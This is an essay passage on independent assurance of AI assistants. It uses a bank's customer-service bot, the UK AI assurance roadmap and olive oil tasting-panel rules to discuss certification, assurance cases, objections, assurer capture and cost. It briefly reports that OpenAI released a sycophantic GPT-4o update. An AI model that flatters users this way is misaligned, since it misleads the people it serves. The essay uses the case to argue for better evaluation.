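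The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve assurers: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with the professionals, and planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It thought the market too immature for the other two options. Best practice is still developing, so certifying a procedure might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. The roadmap doesn't cover certifying AI products.

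A certified process is weaker evidence of helpfulness than a measured result. The bank could run every test on schedule and still release an unhelpful assistant, much as OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update after its usual tests. Olive oil law uses both kinds of check. Member states check the process by reviewing the tasting panels, and the panels check the result by tasting the oil. The bank could have its process certified once a year and its results measured whenever an update substantially changes the assistant's replies.

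### Objections that someone must answer

Experienced staff who read conversations may notice a problem that none of the scores covers. Their observations can serve as evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and links each to the evidence for and against it. Engineers have long used such arguments to show that railways and nuclear plants are safe.

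Suppose the bank claims that a new version is suitable for bereaved customers. The evidence includes ratings from these customers, a check against the list of faults, and a review by staff. The ratings are good, but one reviewer writes that the replies "feel rushed". The ratings might outweigh this remark in an ordinary release meeting, but in an assurance case the bank records it as an objection and doesn't treat the claim as established until someone has answered the objection.

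The reviewer would first identify the conversations that caused the unease. Colleagues who don't know about the objection could then read them alongside others. They might find that the assistant asks for an account number before it offers condolences. The bank could change the order and test the new version with customers. If the bank disagrees with the objection, it could show bereaved customers both versions to find out whether the order matters to them. It could also restrict the claim to later messages, or accept the risk and record who decided to do so and why.

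The assurer can leave open whether the replies feel rushed and check whether the bank kept every objection, whether someone independent of the product team answered each one, and whether each answer cites evidence. These are yes-or-no questions of the kind ForHumanity wants, and its SHOULD rules already allow organisations to document why they accepted a risk. But the assurer should also read a sample of the answers, because a bank could pass all three checks by citing an irrelevant survey.

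This rule would have forced OpenAI to respond to its testers' unease about GPT-4o before the release. OpenAI might still have missed the sycophancy, since the testers had not identified it. Answering objections also takes time, and a reviewer who objects to everything could hold up every release. The bank could record which objections later proved justified, and use that record to decide how long to delay a release over a vague objection.

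### Disagreement, capture, appeals and cost

Two assurers might still reach different conclusions about the same assistant. To check for this, several firms could periodically rate the same replies and publish how far their results differ. The International Olive Council similarly requires leaders of tasting panels to seek ways of comparing their results with those of other panels. Two firms are also more likely to agree on a precise statement, such as that 71% of customers had their problem solved, than on the statement that the assistant is helpful.

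It is harder to prevent the assurer from favoring the client. NTIA warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, but an outsider who hopes for more work from the bank may be lenient too. Liability gives the assurer a reason to be careful, though it may also encourage the assurer to sign only trivial claims. It would be safer if a regulator or the consumer group chose the assurer, or if a public body reviewed assurers' work every year, as EU countries do with tasting panels.

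The bank also controls what the assurer can see. Assurance firms told the UK government that a lack of access to information hindered their work, and clients may withhold information because it is commercially confidential. The UK consortium's tasks include working out what information each type of assurance requires. In the meantime, an assurer can list in its report what it asked for and did not receive.

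For an appeal, the bank has to keep the tested version, its instructions and the replies. If the supplier has retired the model, a second firm can rate the stored replies again but can't test how the assistant handles new questions. The olive oil procedure lets the company contest a rejection but gives consumers no right to contest an approval. Here the consumer group should also be able to ask for a second assessment, because it relies on the bank's statement.

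All this costs money. The European Court of Auditors found that Spain had carried out far fewer category checks than required since 2020, and that Greece had fallen short every year from 2018 to 2022. Greek officials blamed shortages of staff and funding. Certifying a process can also be expensive. The UK roadmap cites a survey in which certification under a major cybersecurity standard took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

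A small bank could not afford a trial with 2,000 customers for every update. It could instead use human raters mainly for conversations about bereavement, debt and fraud, where a bad reply does the most harm, and a model judge for routine questions. The bank could correct the judge's results using a small random sample of human labels. It would have to report the two sets of results separately, because the failure rate among the riskiest conversations would overstate the rate across all conversations.
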